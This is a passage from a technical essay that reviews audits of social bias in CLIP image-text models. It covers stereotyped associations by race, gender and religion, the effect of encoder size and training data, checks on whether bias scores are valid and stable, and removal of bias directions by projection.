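The text and image encoders both contribute to these results. The effect size for Muslims and Christians was 1.48 when Janghorbani and de Melo used only phrases and 1.61 when they used only photographs.

The photographs are the weak point. Janghorbani and de Melo found them with ten to twelve search keywords per group, so they show whatever Flickr users tag with those words. If the photographs for Islam include more scenes of poverty or protest, and those for Christianity more weddings, the scenes alone could produce a large effect size. Janghorbani and de Melo acknowledge that the images contain stereotypes and don't represent the groups. But the scenes can't fully explain the result for "terrorist", because the word also lay near Middle Eastern faces in FairFace, where the crop removes most of the scene.

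### "CEO", "homemaker" and "bossy"

In the OpenCLIP model, a search for "a photo of a CEO" returned mostly White men, and "farmer" returned mostly Indian men. More than half of the top 100 results for "a photo of a homemaker" were Indian women, compared with the seven or so expected if all fourteen groups were equally represented. An audit of gender alone would have found that "homemaker" favours women but missed the skew towards Indian women in particular.

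FairFace makes the Indian results harder to interpret. Kärkkäinen and Joo balanced the races by sampling from different countries, so race in this dataset correlates with geography. Jewellery or a head covering inside the crop could bring a woman's face closer to "homemaker", and harsh sunlight could bring a man's closer to "farmer". CLIP would still have learned these associations, but they would be with clothing or weather, and a photograph of an Indian woman in an office might not trigger them.

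For gender, the highest-scoring behavioural word was "ambitious" for men (0.53) and "bossy" for women (0.60). This is close to a classic stereotype, with a flattering word for men and an insulting one for women. Other top words, such as "handsome" (1.19) and "delivery man" (0.95) for men and "princess" (1.09) for women, are less informative because gender is part of their meaning. A model that gave them a score of zero would have failed to capture that meaning.

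When there are only two groups, women's score on a word is the negative of men's. The highest-scoring crime word for women was "abnormal", at only 0.02, so every other crime word was either nearer to men's faces than to women's or about equally near to both.

OpenAI's 2021 audit tested occupation labels, including high-status ones, on photographs of members of Congress. Unlike the people in FairFace, everyone in this set has the same job, so real differences in occupation can't explain differences between the labels for men and women. Agarwal and colleagues recorded every label that CLIP gave a probability above a chosen threshold. With a list of 300 occupations and a threshold of 4%, the most probable labels for both men and women included "lawmaker", "legislator" and "congressman". At 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" began to appear for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men.

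The audit then used a list of labels that image-recognition services from Google, Amazon and Microsoft had returned for the same photographs. CLIP attached "executive" and "doctor" more often to men. The only four occupations it attached more often to women were "judge" and three names for a newsreader. CLIP also gave women more labels about hair, such as "blonde" and "brown hair". At the 0.5% threshold, however, "executive" appeared for both men and women, and the labels that most distinguished men included "suit" and "tie". The appearance labels given to women remained uncommon for men. The audit's link between "executive" and men therefore depends on the threshold, while the link between women and hair appears at both thresholds.

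### Larger encoders

Results for one CLIP model may not apply to another. Al Sahili and colleagues compared smaller and larger encoders in two families, OpenAI's CLIP and OpenCLIP. They conclude that a larger encoder reduces gender skew in CLIP but increases it in OpenCLIP.

Their results for crime-related labels on FairFace agree with this. The last column of the table gives the estimated difference, in percentage points, between the rates for men and women. Assuming equal numbers of men and women, this difference is 2hg/(2 + g), where h is the share of all faces with a crime label and g is the relative gap.

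| Family and training pairs | Encoder | Faces with a crime label | Relative gender gap | Difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 400 million | Smaller | 8% | 1.19 | 6.0 |
| OpenAI, 400 million | Larger | 13% | 0.23 | 2.7 |
| OpenCLIP, 400 million | Smaller | 6% | 0.45 | 2.2 |
| OpenCLIP, 400 million | Larger | 3% | 2.18 | 3.1 |
| OpenCLIP, 2 billion | Smaller | 5% | 1.07 | 3.5 |
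| OpenCLIP, 2 billion | Larger | 3% | 2.65 | 3.4 |

OpenAI's models improved on both the relative gap and the difference in percentage points, but it is much less certain that OpenCLIP got worse. With two billion training pairs, OpenCLIP's relative gap more than doubled, while the difference in percentage points stayed about the same. The relative gap grew mainly because the larger model gave crime labels to fewer faces. The percentage-point differences are rough because the shares of faces are rounded to whole percentages.

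On PATA, the set of people in everyday scenes, the relative gap also fell with the larger encoder in OpenAI's models, from 1.09 to 0.20. In OpenCLIP it rose from 1.86 to 3.10 with 400 million training pairs but fell from 1.98 to 1.24 with two billion. The conclusion about OpenCLIP thus holds in three of four comparisons, and the one about CLIP holds for crime labels on both sets. For adjectives about warmth and competence, however, CLIP's gender gaps on FairFace rose slightly with the larger encoder, to 0.15 and 0.20. The larger models also received images at a higher resolution, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of encoder size.

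For race, the larger encoder raised the average relative gap in OpenAI's result on FairFace from 1.81 to 5.28. OpenAI's own audit suggests how such a large gap can arise. For its seven crime rates from 2021, the relative gap averaged over all pairs of groups is about 4.5. The six pairs that include East Asian faces supply three quarters of the total, because the gap in each is divided by the East Asian rate of 1.3%. A large racial gap can therefore mean that one group hardly ever receives the label, rather than that one group receives it far more often than all the others.

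The two audits of OpenAI's larger model agree only in part. Both found that about 13% of faces received crime labels. But the relative gender gap was 0.68 in the 2021 audit and 0.23 in the audit by Al Sahili and colleagues, and the share of faces given non-human labels was 4.9% in the first and rounded to zero in the second. The 0.23 gap is therefore not a fixed property of the model, and differences in the labels or image resolution could explain why the results differ.

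### Training data

Al Sahili and colleagues also compared OpenAI's models with OpenCLIP models of the same size, trained on the same number of pairs from LAION. They conclude that LAION improves gender fairness and increases racial skew, but their crime results mostly show the opposite. In four comparisons, covering two encoder sizes and two sets of photographs, the gender gap was larger with LAION in three and the racial gap was larger in only one. Increasing the LAION data from 400 million to two billion pairs had no consistent effect. On FairFace, it raised the gender gap for both encoder sizes, but lowered the racial gap for the smaller encoder and raised it for the larger one.

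Six models are too few to separate the influence of data from that of size. Ghate and colleagues tested 131 models, which had between 102 million and 5 billion parameters and were trained on 26 datasets. They used regression to predict a model's effect size on association tests from its dataset, number of training pairs, encoder type and number of parameters, and only the dataset was a significant predictor.

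This is consistent with Al Sahili and colleagues' result for size, because the average effect across many families can be close to zero if a larger encoder lowers bias in one family and raises it in another. The studies also measured different things, since Ghate and colleagues tested associations with pleasant and unpleasant words, not with crime.

The baseline was CC12M, a set of 12 million image-caption pairs whose makers had replaced people's names with the word "person". On average, models trained on LAION had effect sizes 0.333 higher than those trained on CC12M. The difference was 0.351 for OpenAI's data, 0.387 for WebLI (the Google dataset behind the SigLIP models), and 0.608 for datasets that a neural network had filtered to keep the most useful pairs. *Who's in and who's out?* had predicted something similar for filtering with CLIP, on the grounds that a biased filter will keep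 more of the content that matches its biases.

But these coefficients pool all 26 tests, and 8 of those compare flowers with insects or musical instruments with weapons. Those 8 had the largest effect sizes, averaging above 1. A dataset can therefore get a high coefficient partly because its models are better at placing flowers near pleasant words, which is not a social bias. The low baseline may also have little to do with fairness. Some of the text tests represent racial groups by typical first names, and a model that has seen few names in its captions has had little chance to learn associations with them.

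The results for photographs of people were often the reverse of the stereotypes. Ghate and colleagues found that, on average across the models, photographs of African American people were closer to pleasant words than those of European American people, and photographs of older people were closer than those of younger people. A model can therefore appear to have no bias, or a reversed one, on pleasantness and still place one group's faces near "felon" or "terrorist".

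Ghate and colleagues also report that models with more bias tend to perform better on a benchmark of 35 image tasks. This pattern appears mostly in the flower and instrument tests, where correlations between effect size and performance ranged from 0.44 to 0.82. For race, they found a significant positive correlation only when both the groups and the attributes were pictures (0.35). For gender, the correlation was −0.51 when the test used photographs of people and words for pleasantness. People usually associate pleasantness with women more than men, but the better-performing models tended to show less of this association.

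## Checking that a score measures what it claims to measure

An auditor can calculate an association score correctly and still misread it. Hausladen and colleagues point out that if younger people smile more in photographs, a score labelled "age and warmth" partly measures smiling. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2021) apply two concepts from the social sciences to such problems, reliability and construct validity. A measure is reliable if repeating it gives about the same result, and it has construct validity if the result reflects what the measure is named after. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which applies the same framework to language models that grade text, explains that random errors reduce reliability and systematic errors reduce validity.

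*Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020), which applies the concept of validity to search engines, breaks it down into questions about whether a measure agrees with other measures of the same thing and what else it captures. No single experiment answers these questions for CLIP, so auditors have to combine several kinds of evidence.

### Known answers

The easiest check is to run the procedure on a question with an undisputed answer. People find flowers more pleasant than insects, so if a test puts insects closer to the pleasant words, something is wrong with the images, the word list, the code or the model. Ghate and colleagues included this test in their comparison of 131 CLIP models. The average effect size was above 1 whether the flowers and insects were pictures or words, and whether the pleasant and unpleasant items were pictures or words.

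Passing the flower and insect test shows that the formula and the encoders work, but it is weak evidence that a race or age score computed with the same formula is valid. Flowers and insects differ far more, both in appearance and in how people write about them, than two groups of faces do. In Ghate and colleagues' results, the effect sizes for race and age varied more between models than those for flowers did. The age score also changed sign with the medium, favouring older people when computed from photographs and younger people when computed from names and words. Ghate and colleagues suggest that the older names are too rare for the models to represent well. If so, the text version of the test partly measures how common a name is.

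Testing for a visible trait is a closer comparison, because the test then uses faces. *Interactive Discovery and Exploration of Visual Bias in Generative Text-to-Image Models* (2025) describes two such tests, each with 50 hand-picked FairFace images per group. Both measured D, the largest gap between the two groups' cumulative distributions of similarity, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. For "beard", D between men and women was 0.653, a highly significant difference. For "person", D between Latino and White faces was 0.16, which was not significant (p = 0.548). The study counts both results as passes.

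I would trust only the first.

With 50 faces per group, D has to reach about 0.28 to be significant at the 5% level, so the test could easily have missed a gap as large as the one between Black faces and other faces on "felon" in the So-B-IT audit. A known-answer test also needs an answer that people can establish without using CLIP, and it isn't clear that "person" has one. In Wolfe and Caliskan's labelling test, "a photo of a person" was the best match for nearly half of White faces but for no more than 5% of Latino ones.

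The usual check on a gender direction is whether it sorts labelled faces correctly. Radford and colleagues tested two classifiers on FairFace, one that used only prompts and one that they fitted to CLIP's image embeddings. An auditor has to test a fitted classifier on faces that were not used to fit it. In a space of 512 dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always separate 220 faces into any two groups, even random ones, so perfect accuracy on the faces used for fitting is not evidence that the classifier measures gender.

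High accuracy on new faces shows that the direction separates men from women, but it doesn't make the direction a good measure of stereotyping, because many directions can classify faces equally well and still give the same word different scores. Suppose embeddings had two coordinates, one for jaw shape and one for short hair, and that men in the photographs score +1 on both and women −1 on both. Captions about rock guitarists often accompany pictures of long-haired men, so "rock guitarist" lies at 0.2 on jaw shape and −0.3 on short hair. Either coordinate alone classifies every photograph correctly, but "rock guitarist" falls on the men's side by jaw shape and on the women's side by hair.

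| Direction | Men's faces | Women's faces | "Rock guitarist" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jaw only | +1 | −1 | +0.20 |
| Short hair only | +1 | −1 | −0.30 |
| Average of the two | +1 | −1 | −0.05 |

All three directions classify every face correctly, but "rock guitarist" scores as male on the first and female on the other two. More test faces would help tell the directions apart only if they included some where jaw and hair don't go together, such as those of long-haired men.

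A model could recognise gender without stereotyping it, by identifying every man and woman correctly while placing every occupation equally close to both genders. *CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) notes that a model unable to recognise gender would be undesirable, since it might not distinguish "father" from "mother" in a caption.

### Stability and random baselines

*Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures* (2021) distinguishes three kinds of consistency, all of which apply to CLIP. Retraining the model with a different random seed should give similar scores. Different scoring formulas should agree on the sign and rough size of a bias. Words that stand for the same concept should also give similar scores.

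Most auditors lack the resources to retrain CLIP, but they can easily check synonyms. If "CEO" leans towards men while "chief executive" and "head of a company" don't, the auditor has learned more about the abbreviation than about the job. Auditors can check templates the same way, since a change of wording was enough to reverse the race result in the ML-EAT experiments. Wording can also affect measures other than cosines. *Ask Me Again Differently* (2025) reports that when five chat-style models answered yes-or-no questions about whether a pictured person had some trait, rewording the question significantly changed the probability of "Yes".

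The choice of photographs matters just as much. *From Global to Local* (2025) concludes that social bias in CLIP is not uniform and depends on the data used to measure it, which is consistent with OpenAI's two models swapping ranks between FairFace and PATA. A drop in effect size from 0.5 to 0.3 on a new set of faces is harmless because the association still has the same direction. If the sign changes, though, the auditor can report the result only for the photographs tested. A stable result can also be wrong. If women smile more than men in every collection, the error this causes will appear in all of them.

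Auditors also need to know what score a meaningless direction would produce. In research on concept activation vectors, *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) warns that even a set of random pictures yields a direction. It proposes rebuilding a concept's direction many times, typically 500, against different random pictures. Each direction gets a score for how often moving an image's internal representation along it favours a given class, and a t-test checks whether the average score differs from 0.5. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes a variant that instead compares the scores with those of directions built from two random sets of pictures.

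In *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021), the t-test had a false positive rate of 100%, while a permutation test had a rate of 0% on the same concepts. Scores from shuffled labels were not normally distributed, and the t-test underestimated how much they varied.

A random direction is a poor baseline in CLIP. Two random directions in 512 dimensions have an absolute cosine of about 0.04, but real embeddings don't spread evenly over all dimensions. A better baseline is a direction built from two random halves of the same faces. The auditor should compare raw differences in average similarity, without rescaling the directions to length one, because the difference between two random halves is small and rescaling would make it look as important as the difference between men and women.

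### Reading a study of 220 faces

Konavoor, Dandekar and colleagues (2025) used this kind of baseline in *Vision-Language Models display a strong gender bias*. They used four CLIP models to compare face-cropped photographs of 110 men and 110 women with phrases about jobs and activities. Each phrase's score was its average cosine similarity with the men's faces minus its average with the women's.

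In one model, ViT-B/32, the average absolute score was 0.42. This average would be above zero even if gender had no effect, because each phrase lies slightly nearer to one group by chance. To measure this chance level, Konavoor and colleagues pooled the faces, divided them at random into two groups of 110 and computed the scores again. The average was 0.21, so grouping by gender gave twice the chance level. In the other three models, the ratio was between 1.84 and 1.95.

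If the true scores and the chance errors are independent and both follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the squares of their average sizes add. The true scores then have an average size of √(0.42² − 0.21²), or about 0.36, so noise accounts for much less than half of the 0.42.

Konavoor and colleagues give only the average of the random divisions, but readers also need the spread. All the phrases share the same faces, so a division that puts more smiling people on one side by chance shifts the results for many phrases at once. A ratio of 2 would be weak evidence that the two groups of photographs differ if one random division in ten reached 0.42, and strong evidence if none in a thousand did. Even then, the cause could be smiling or lighting.

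The results by category are harder to accept. Positive scores lean towards men.

| Category | Score | 95% interval as printed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emotional labour | −0.178 | −0.674 to −0.104 |
| Cognitive labour | −0.410 | −0.184 to −0.008 |
| Domestic labour | 1.180 | 0.097 to 0.080 |
| Technical labour | −0.898 | −0.012 to 0.080 |
| Professional roles | 0.835 | −0.284 to 0.110 |
| Physical labour | 0.297 | 0.034 to 0.208 |

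A bootstrap interval for an average should contain that average, because it is calculated from the averages of resampled phrases, which cluster around the original. Only the interval for emotional labour contains its average. The interval for domestic labour also has its bounds in reverse order, and the intervals for technical labour and professional roles include zero, although the study assigns both categories a direction.

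Two of the labour scores lean in directions that conflict with the rest of the study. Domestic labour, which includes "childcare provider", leans strongly towards men, and technical labour, which includes "mechanical engineer", leans strongly towards women. Yet Konavoor and colleagues list "engineer" among the phrases nearest to men in two models and "caregiver" among those nearest to women in two. Reversing every sign wouldn't fix this, because emotional and physical labour already lean the way the stereotype predicts.

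The six scores also can't all come from one model. A comparison of the four models gives domestic labour the same score, 1.18, in ViT-B/32, but lists cognitive labour, at −0.41, as that model's most female category. If the −0.898 for technical labour also came from ViT-B/32, technical labour would be more female than cognitive labour.

The reported difference of 1.18 is also too large for the stated formula. A difference that size between average cosines would require values such as 0.60 for men and −0.58 for women, but CLIP's average cosines between pictures and words usually lie between 0.1 and 0.3. Perhaps Konavoor and colleagues divided the scores by a standard deviation without mentioning it. But if they had used the standard deviation across all faces, splitting 220 faces randomly in half would produce an average difference of about 0.11, not 0.21.

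The number of phrases is uncertain. The abstract mentions 150 statements in six categories of labour, while a table in the study lists 200 occupations in those categories and 120 activities in six others, or 320 in all. The ratio of 2 between the averages doesn't depend on the units, so it is still some evidence of a gender difference if both averages were calculated the same way. The category scores can't be used until someone recomputes them.

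### Human first impressions

Some audits measure things that psychologists have already measured in people, so researchers can compare the two sets of results face by face. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison for 43 CLIP models. The human data came from the One Million Impressions dataset, in which at least 30 people rated each of 1,004 generated faces on 34 attributes by moving a slider between two poles, such as "trustworthy" and "untrustworthy".

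To imitate the slider, Wolfe and colleagues scored each face by its similarity to a prompt for one end of the scale minus its similarity to a prompt for the other end. CLIP handles negation badly, so they used opposites like "shy" instead of "not outgoing". For attributes with no opposite, such as ethnicity, the second prompt was "a photo of someone". They then computed the rank correlation between the CLIP scores and the average human ratings over all 1,004 faces. This correlation is 1 if CLIP and the raters put the faces in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

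Of the 43 models, 27 differed systematically in training data, with nine models for each of three dataset sizes. The table gives average correlations for some attributes.

| Attribute | 80 million pairs | 400 million pairs | 2 billion pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Happy | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Gender | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Middle Eastern | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Black | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
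| White | −0.03 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Electable | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Smart | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Gay | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Trustworthy | −0.06 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Alert | −0.14 | −0.17 | −0.29 |

The scores for happiness and gender clearly track how people perceive the faces, but the score for "White" is unrelated to how White the faces look to people. Captions seldom mention that someone is White, so the difference between the embeddings of "a photo of someone who is White" and "a photo of someone" may have little to do with appearance. The score for "alert" is worse, since the models trained on the most data tend to give higher scores to faces that people see as less alert. An audit that used either prompt would measure something other than the attribute named in the prompt.

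Wolfe and colleagues conclude that human-like impressions of traits nobody can see in a face, such as trustworthiness and sexuality, emerge only in models trained on the largest dataset. The results support this for trustworthiness, where the correlation with human judgements rose from close to zero with 400 million image-text pairs to 0.36 with two billion, a large and statistically significant difference. But the claim is too strong for unobservable traits in general. The correlations for who looks smart and who looks electable were already 0.45 and 0.50 with 400 million pairs, and did not improve with more. The correlation for sexuality rose with each increase in data, from 0.30 to 0.41 to 0.49, so it was already present in models trained on less than the largest dataset.

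The more raters agreed with one another about an attribute, the more closely CLIP tended to match them. Across the 34 attributes, this correlation ranged from 0.72 to 0.76, depending on the model family. In a regression on the 27 models, rater agreement had by far the strongest effect, dataset size had a smaller but significant effect, and the number of parameters had no detectable effect. Wolfe and colleagues infer that CLIP learns a bias more readily when a society shares it widely.

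Low correlations for attributes like "familiar" may reflect the ratings as much as the models. When raters disagree, their average is noisy, which limits how strongly any other measure can correlate with it. If the average has a reliability of 0.36, for example, another measure can't be expected to correlate with it above √0.36, or 0.6, even if it captures the raters' shared impression perfectly.

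A close match between CLIP scores and human ratings also doesn't explain why they match. People tended to rate the same faces as trustworthy and cute, while the CLIP model that Wolfe and colleagues examined for this tended to score the same faces as trustworthy, smart and happy, so its trustworthiness score may depend heavily on smiles. A correlation across individual faces doesn't validate a difference between groups either, because CLIP could rank the faces within each race much as people do and still raise the score of every face of one race. To test for that, an auditor would have to compare the gap between groups in the CLIP scores with the gap in the human ratings.

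### What the captions contain

If CLIP learned an association from its training data, the data should contain it. Hamidieh and colleagues looked for occupational stereotypes in LAION-400M by finding captions that contain both an occupation and a gendered pronoun.

| Word | Captions counted | Male share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CEO | 11,939 | 74.2% |
| Porter | 2,784 | 67.9% |
| Farmer | 11,493 | 67.4% |
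| Assistant | 12,423 | 56.4% |
| Housekeeper | 787 | 34.3% |
| Nurse | 18,742 | 31.0% |
| Maid | 6,917 | 27.9% |

These counts fit the associations in the embeddings, but they are a rough check. A pronoun in a caption may refer to someone other than the nurse or the CEO, and "Porter" is also a surname. Hamidieh and colleagues chose the words because CLIP had already shown stereotypes for them, so the table can't reveal cases where captions and embeddings disagree. In addition, the OpenCLIP model whose scores they published was trained on LAION's two-billion-pair collection, not on LAION-400M.

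Girrbach and colleagues avoided the problem with pronouns by labelling the people in the pictures. An object detector drew boxes around 276.8 million people in LAION-400M. After discarding boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, the team had 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images. Three multimodal chat models labelled a sample of these. The team then trained its own classifiers on the boxes where all three models agreed, though for some pictures of mixed groups it accepted agreement between two. On held-out boxes selected the same way, the classifiers were 97.2% accurate for gender and 87.4% for race.

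About 42% of the boxes showed men and 35% showed women. More than half gave no clear indication of race. About 28% showed people perceived as White, roughly four times as many as the next largest group, people perceived as Black.

The 206% excess of Middle Eastern people in pictures with crime-related captions is measured against these shares, a baseline that pronoun counts lack. The excess was only 13% to 20% for Latino, Southeast Asian and South Asian people. Among all captions that weren't neutral in tone, 40% of those for Middle Eastern people were negative, the highest figure for any racial group, as were 33% of those for men and 21% of those for women.

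The figure of 206% supports the audits that placed "terrorist" near Middle Eastern faces, but it combines all 63 words, including "hacker" and "parole". The race labels could also inflate the figure. Girrbach and colleagues built their classifiers from SigLIP, a model closely related to CLIP, and found training pictures for the race classifier by searching captions for terms such as country names. If the classifier treats a desert or a uniform as a sign that someone is Middle Eastern, much as the gender classifier sometimes relied on clothing, it will label too many people in pictures of war and terrorism as Middle Eastern.

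The captions predicted CLIP's gender scores for 2,261 social categories best when the pictures of men and women came from the training data, LAION-400M. The linear fit explained 71% of the variance with those pictures, compared with 57% with pictures from CausalFace and 64% with pictures from Phase, another labelled set of photographs. The results were similar for twelve CLIP models. This is good evidence that gender scores reflect something in the training data, not only chance differences between faces.

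The fit was worse for So-B-IT's words, many of which are adjectives that often describe things other than people. The correlation was positive but low among 59 crime words and, separately, among 42 personality traits. Girrbach and colleagues attribute this to the small number of words. It may also be because nearly all the crime words are associated more with men in both the captions and the embeddings, which leaves little variation to predict. Either way, the high R² for thousands of social categories doesn't validate a claim that CLIP associates "thief" with men more strongly than it does "fraud".

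A high R² doesn't show that a score of zero means neutral, because a straight line fits just as well if every score shifts by the same amount. Categories that appeared about equally often with men and women in the captions tended to lean towards men in CLIP. An auditor who treats zero as neutral would call such a category biased, although its captions were balanced.

The same comparison was inconclusive for race. The evidence that captions link Middle Eastern people with crime is therefore much stronger than the evidence that those captions produced the scores.

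Even for gender, prediction across words doesn't prove cause. CLIP might associate "pilot" with men because of captions about pilots, or because cockpits resemble other machines and captions link machines with men. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, who give this example, ran an experiment that can separate cause from correlation. They trained more than 150 CLIP models on Google's WebLI data, some on the original image-text pairs and some on a version balanced to remove the correlation between gender and occupation, with three random seeds for each setting.

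The association score compares how CLIP chooses between an occupation and an empty label for pictures of men and women, averaging the difference between the two groups over all occupations. On FairFace, UTKFace and a third set with more everyday scenes, training on balanced data lowered this score, and training for longer on the original data raised it. When a model was trained on both versions, the score depended on how much of the training used balanced data, regardless of which version came first. So the score responds to associations in the training data. But also balancing the data for related objects, such as briefcases and computers, made the result worse, probably because the algorithm couldn't satisfy all the constraints at once. The experiment covers gender and occupation, and there is no comparable result here for race and crime.

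### Which associations are harmful

None of these checks can establish that an association is harmful. Hamidieh and colleagues chose words that they believed could lead to harmful associations, and in their tables they highlight words with strongly negative sentiment. This is a reasonable way to find insults, but it works poorly for stereotypes that sound like praise. In the education and employment category, the highest-scoring word was "dumb" for White faces (0.33) and "smart" for East Asian faces (0.44). A sentiment rule flags only "dumb", but many people would object more to "smart" because it repeats a familiar stereotype that can burden East Asian people.

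Girrbach and colleagues met the same difficulty in the training data when they found that descriptions of Southeast Asian people in LAION-400M featured markets and food unusually often. They accept that this may reflect real conditions but consider it potentially problematic because it can make the region look underdeveloped. Someone who grew up near such a market might see nothing wrong with it. With more faces, better templates and complete caption counts, researchers could measure the association more precisely, but that would not resolve this disagreement.

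## Removing a direction and looking inside the encoder

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, trained a linear classifier that predicted gender from CLIP's embeddings of FairFace faces with 94.7% accuracy. The embeddings therefore contain information about gender, but a search for "CEO" may not depend on it, because the information could lie in a part of the embedding that doesn't affect the scores for that word. To find out, a researcher has to remove or change the part that carries the attribute and then recompute the search results or labels.

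### Removal by projection

The usual intervention puts the directions to be removed into the columns of a matrix A and multiplies every embedding by

P = I − A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves an embedding unchanged. The second term picks out the part of the embedding that lies along the columns of A. The inverse in the middle corrects for columns that overlap or differ in length. Subtracting that part leaves an embedding at right angles to every removed direction.

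Suppose a man's face is at (0.8, 0, 0.6), a woman's face is at (0, 0.8, 0.6) and the prompt for "CEO" is at (0.6, 0, 0.8).

1. The difference between the faces is (0.8, −0.8, 0). Its length doesn't matter, so A can be the single column (1, −1, 0).
2. AᵀA is 1 + 1 = 2, and its inverse is ½.
3. P has the rows (½, ½, 0), (½, ½, 0) and (0, 0, 1).
4. Multiplying by P moves both faces to (0.4, 0.4, 0.6).
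5. The dot product of "CEO" with the man's face falls from 0.96 to 0.72, and with the woman's face it rises from 0.48 to 0.72.

The gender direction had added 0.24 to the man's score and subtracted 0.24 from the woman's. A different word at (0.5, 0.5, 0.71) would score 0.83 with both faces before and after the removal. Gender is equally easy to read from the faces whichever word the auditor tests, but it affects only the scores for "CEO".

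With real photographs, removing the direction of the difference between the group averages makes the two averages identical, so the average gap for every word becomes zero. This follows from arithmetic for any model, so an auditor learns nothing by measuring the average gap again on the same faces. The test needs a different measurement, such as the make-up of the top 100, the labels the faces receive, or the gap on new faces.

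### What a removal leaves behind

An attribute can survive removal because the embedding contains it more than once. In the earlier example of jaw shape and short hair, a classifier might use only the jaw. Removing that coordinate would still leave hair, which is enough to classify every face.

Gender information can also survive in a form that a linear classifier can't use well. Suppose that on some remaining direction all women score close to 0, while half the men score about +1 and the other half about −1. The group averages are equal, but squaring the scores separates men from women almost perfectly. A search for a word that points along this direction would return only men.

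Some methods also leave half of the model unchanged. If an engineer removes gender from the captions alone, the image embeddings stay the same and anyone can still read gender from them.

### How many gender directions there are

Zhao and colleagues argue that an attribute such as gender occupies several dimensions. Their method, Subspace Projection Debiasing, fits a logistic classifier to the embeddings, removes the direction it uses, fits another classifier to what remains, and repeats. It then adds the same neutral vector to every embedding, which restores some of the lost content without adding differences between faces. The table gives the percentage accuracy of new linear classifiers fitted to FairFace embeddings from OpenAI's smaller transformer model after different removals.

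| Removed | Gender | Race | Age |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 94.7 | 71.4 | 60.2 |
| 1 gender direction | 92.9 | 71.4 | 60.2 |
| 5 gender directions | 67.7 | 71.5 | 60.1 |
| 10 gender directions | 59.3 | 71.5 | 59.8 |
| 10 race directions | 68.3 | 19.1 | 47.5 |
| 10 age directions | 55.5 | 30.8 | 29.6 |
| Chance | 50.0 | 14.3 | 11.1 |

Removing one gender direction has little effect, so an auditor shouldn't call the normal of a single classifier "the" gender direction. The labels on the other directions are also doubtful, because removing ten directions that the method chose to predict age erased more information about gender than removing ten that it chose to predict gender.

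Linear removal doesn't always need several directions, however. With two groups, removing the difference between their averages is enough for the faces used to compute it. Both groups then have the same average, and no logistic classifier can achieve a lower loss on those faces than one that ignores the face and always gives the same answer. Zhao and colleagues needed more directions because they removed classifier normals, which can differ a good deal from the difference between averages. The difference between averages isn't the only direction that reveals gender, and it changes somewhat with the photographs used.

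Zhao and colleagues set out to improve on Selective Feature Imputation for Debiasing (SFID), which finds the 100 of 512 coordinates most useful for predicting an attribute and replaces them with neutral values, rather than removing a direction. SFID lowered the accuracy of predicting gender only from 94.7% to 94.0%. Zhao and colleagues found that 37 of the 100 coordinates for gender were among the 100 for race, about twice the 19.5 expected by chance. They describe the overlap among attributes as severe, but age and race shared only 20 coordinates, about what would be expected by chance.

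The results for the model's outputs differ from those for the classifiers. Zhao and colleagues had the same CLIP model label photographs from FACET, a benchmark of people in 52 occupations, and measured how much the share of people receiving each label differed between groups. The average difference was 11.60 in the original model. Their method, with five directions removed, lowered it to 9.94, and SFID lowered it to 10.15. In an image search with gender-neutral captions, the average skew of the top 100 images fell from 0.172 to 0.070 with their method and to 0.074 with SFID.

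One method removed most of the gender information that a linear classifier could use and the other removed almost none, yet they changed the outputs by nearly the same amount. The classifiers and the output tests used different photographs, and the uncertainties are large (a standard deviation of about 0.8 for each of the two FACET results). Even so, how well a classifier can identify gender from the embeddings is clearly a poor predictor of how unevenly the model labels men and women.

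A supplement to *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* varies the number of directions removed from a CLIP model with a convolutional encoder. Search skew was 0.161 with one direction removed, 0.118 with five and 0.117 with ten. The share of searches that ranked the correct picture first fell from 57.1% to 57.0% and then 55.3%. Removing more than five directions therefore lowered accuracy without making the results noticeably more balanced.

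### Side effects on other attributes

To reduce gender bias in DebiasCLIP, Berg and colleagues used training rather than projection. They trained a few extra tokens to put in front of each text query, so that a second network couldn't tell a person's gender from the similarity scores. In the So-B-IT audit, DebiasCLIP had the least gender bias but the most racial bias. Hamidieh and colleagues found that, compared with OpenAI's model, it associated "terrorist" more closely with Middle Eastern men and less closely with Middle Eastern women. It also associated words such as "ambitious" and "rich" more closely with White people of both genders, and the gap between men and women on these words shrank mainly for White people.

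Hamidieh and colleagues conclude that debiasing one attribute can increase bias on others. However, they compared DebiasCLIP, whose image encoder divides pictures into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, with an OpenAI model whose encoder uses patches of 32 by 32. Some of the difference in racial bias may therefore have existed before debiasing. A fair test would be to audit the same encoder with and without the extra tokens.

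Al Sahili and colleagues did make before-and-after comparisons, with three methods that change only the text side:

- Bias Prompts removes the embeddings of words for gender and race from the captions by projection. A calibration step then brings pairs such as "male doctor" and "female doctor" together.
- Prompt Array is Berg and colleagues' method of adding trained tokens.
- SANER trains a small layer that moves a neutral caption to equal distances from its male and female versions, and leaves captions that mention gender alone.

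They tested Bias Prompts on six models and the other two methods on the four OpenCLIP models, using both FairFace and PATA's everyday scenes in each case. The table shows how many times the relative gap in crime-related labels fell.

| Method | Gender gap fell | Racial gap fell | Share of all faces with a crime label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bias Prompts | 9 of 12 | 3 of 12 | Rose in all 12 |
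| Prompt Array | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 | Changed by less than 2 points |
| SANER | 4 of 8 | 5 of 8 | From 2 points lower to 4 points higher |

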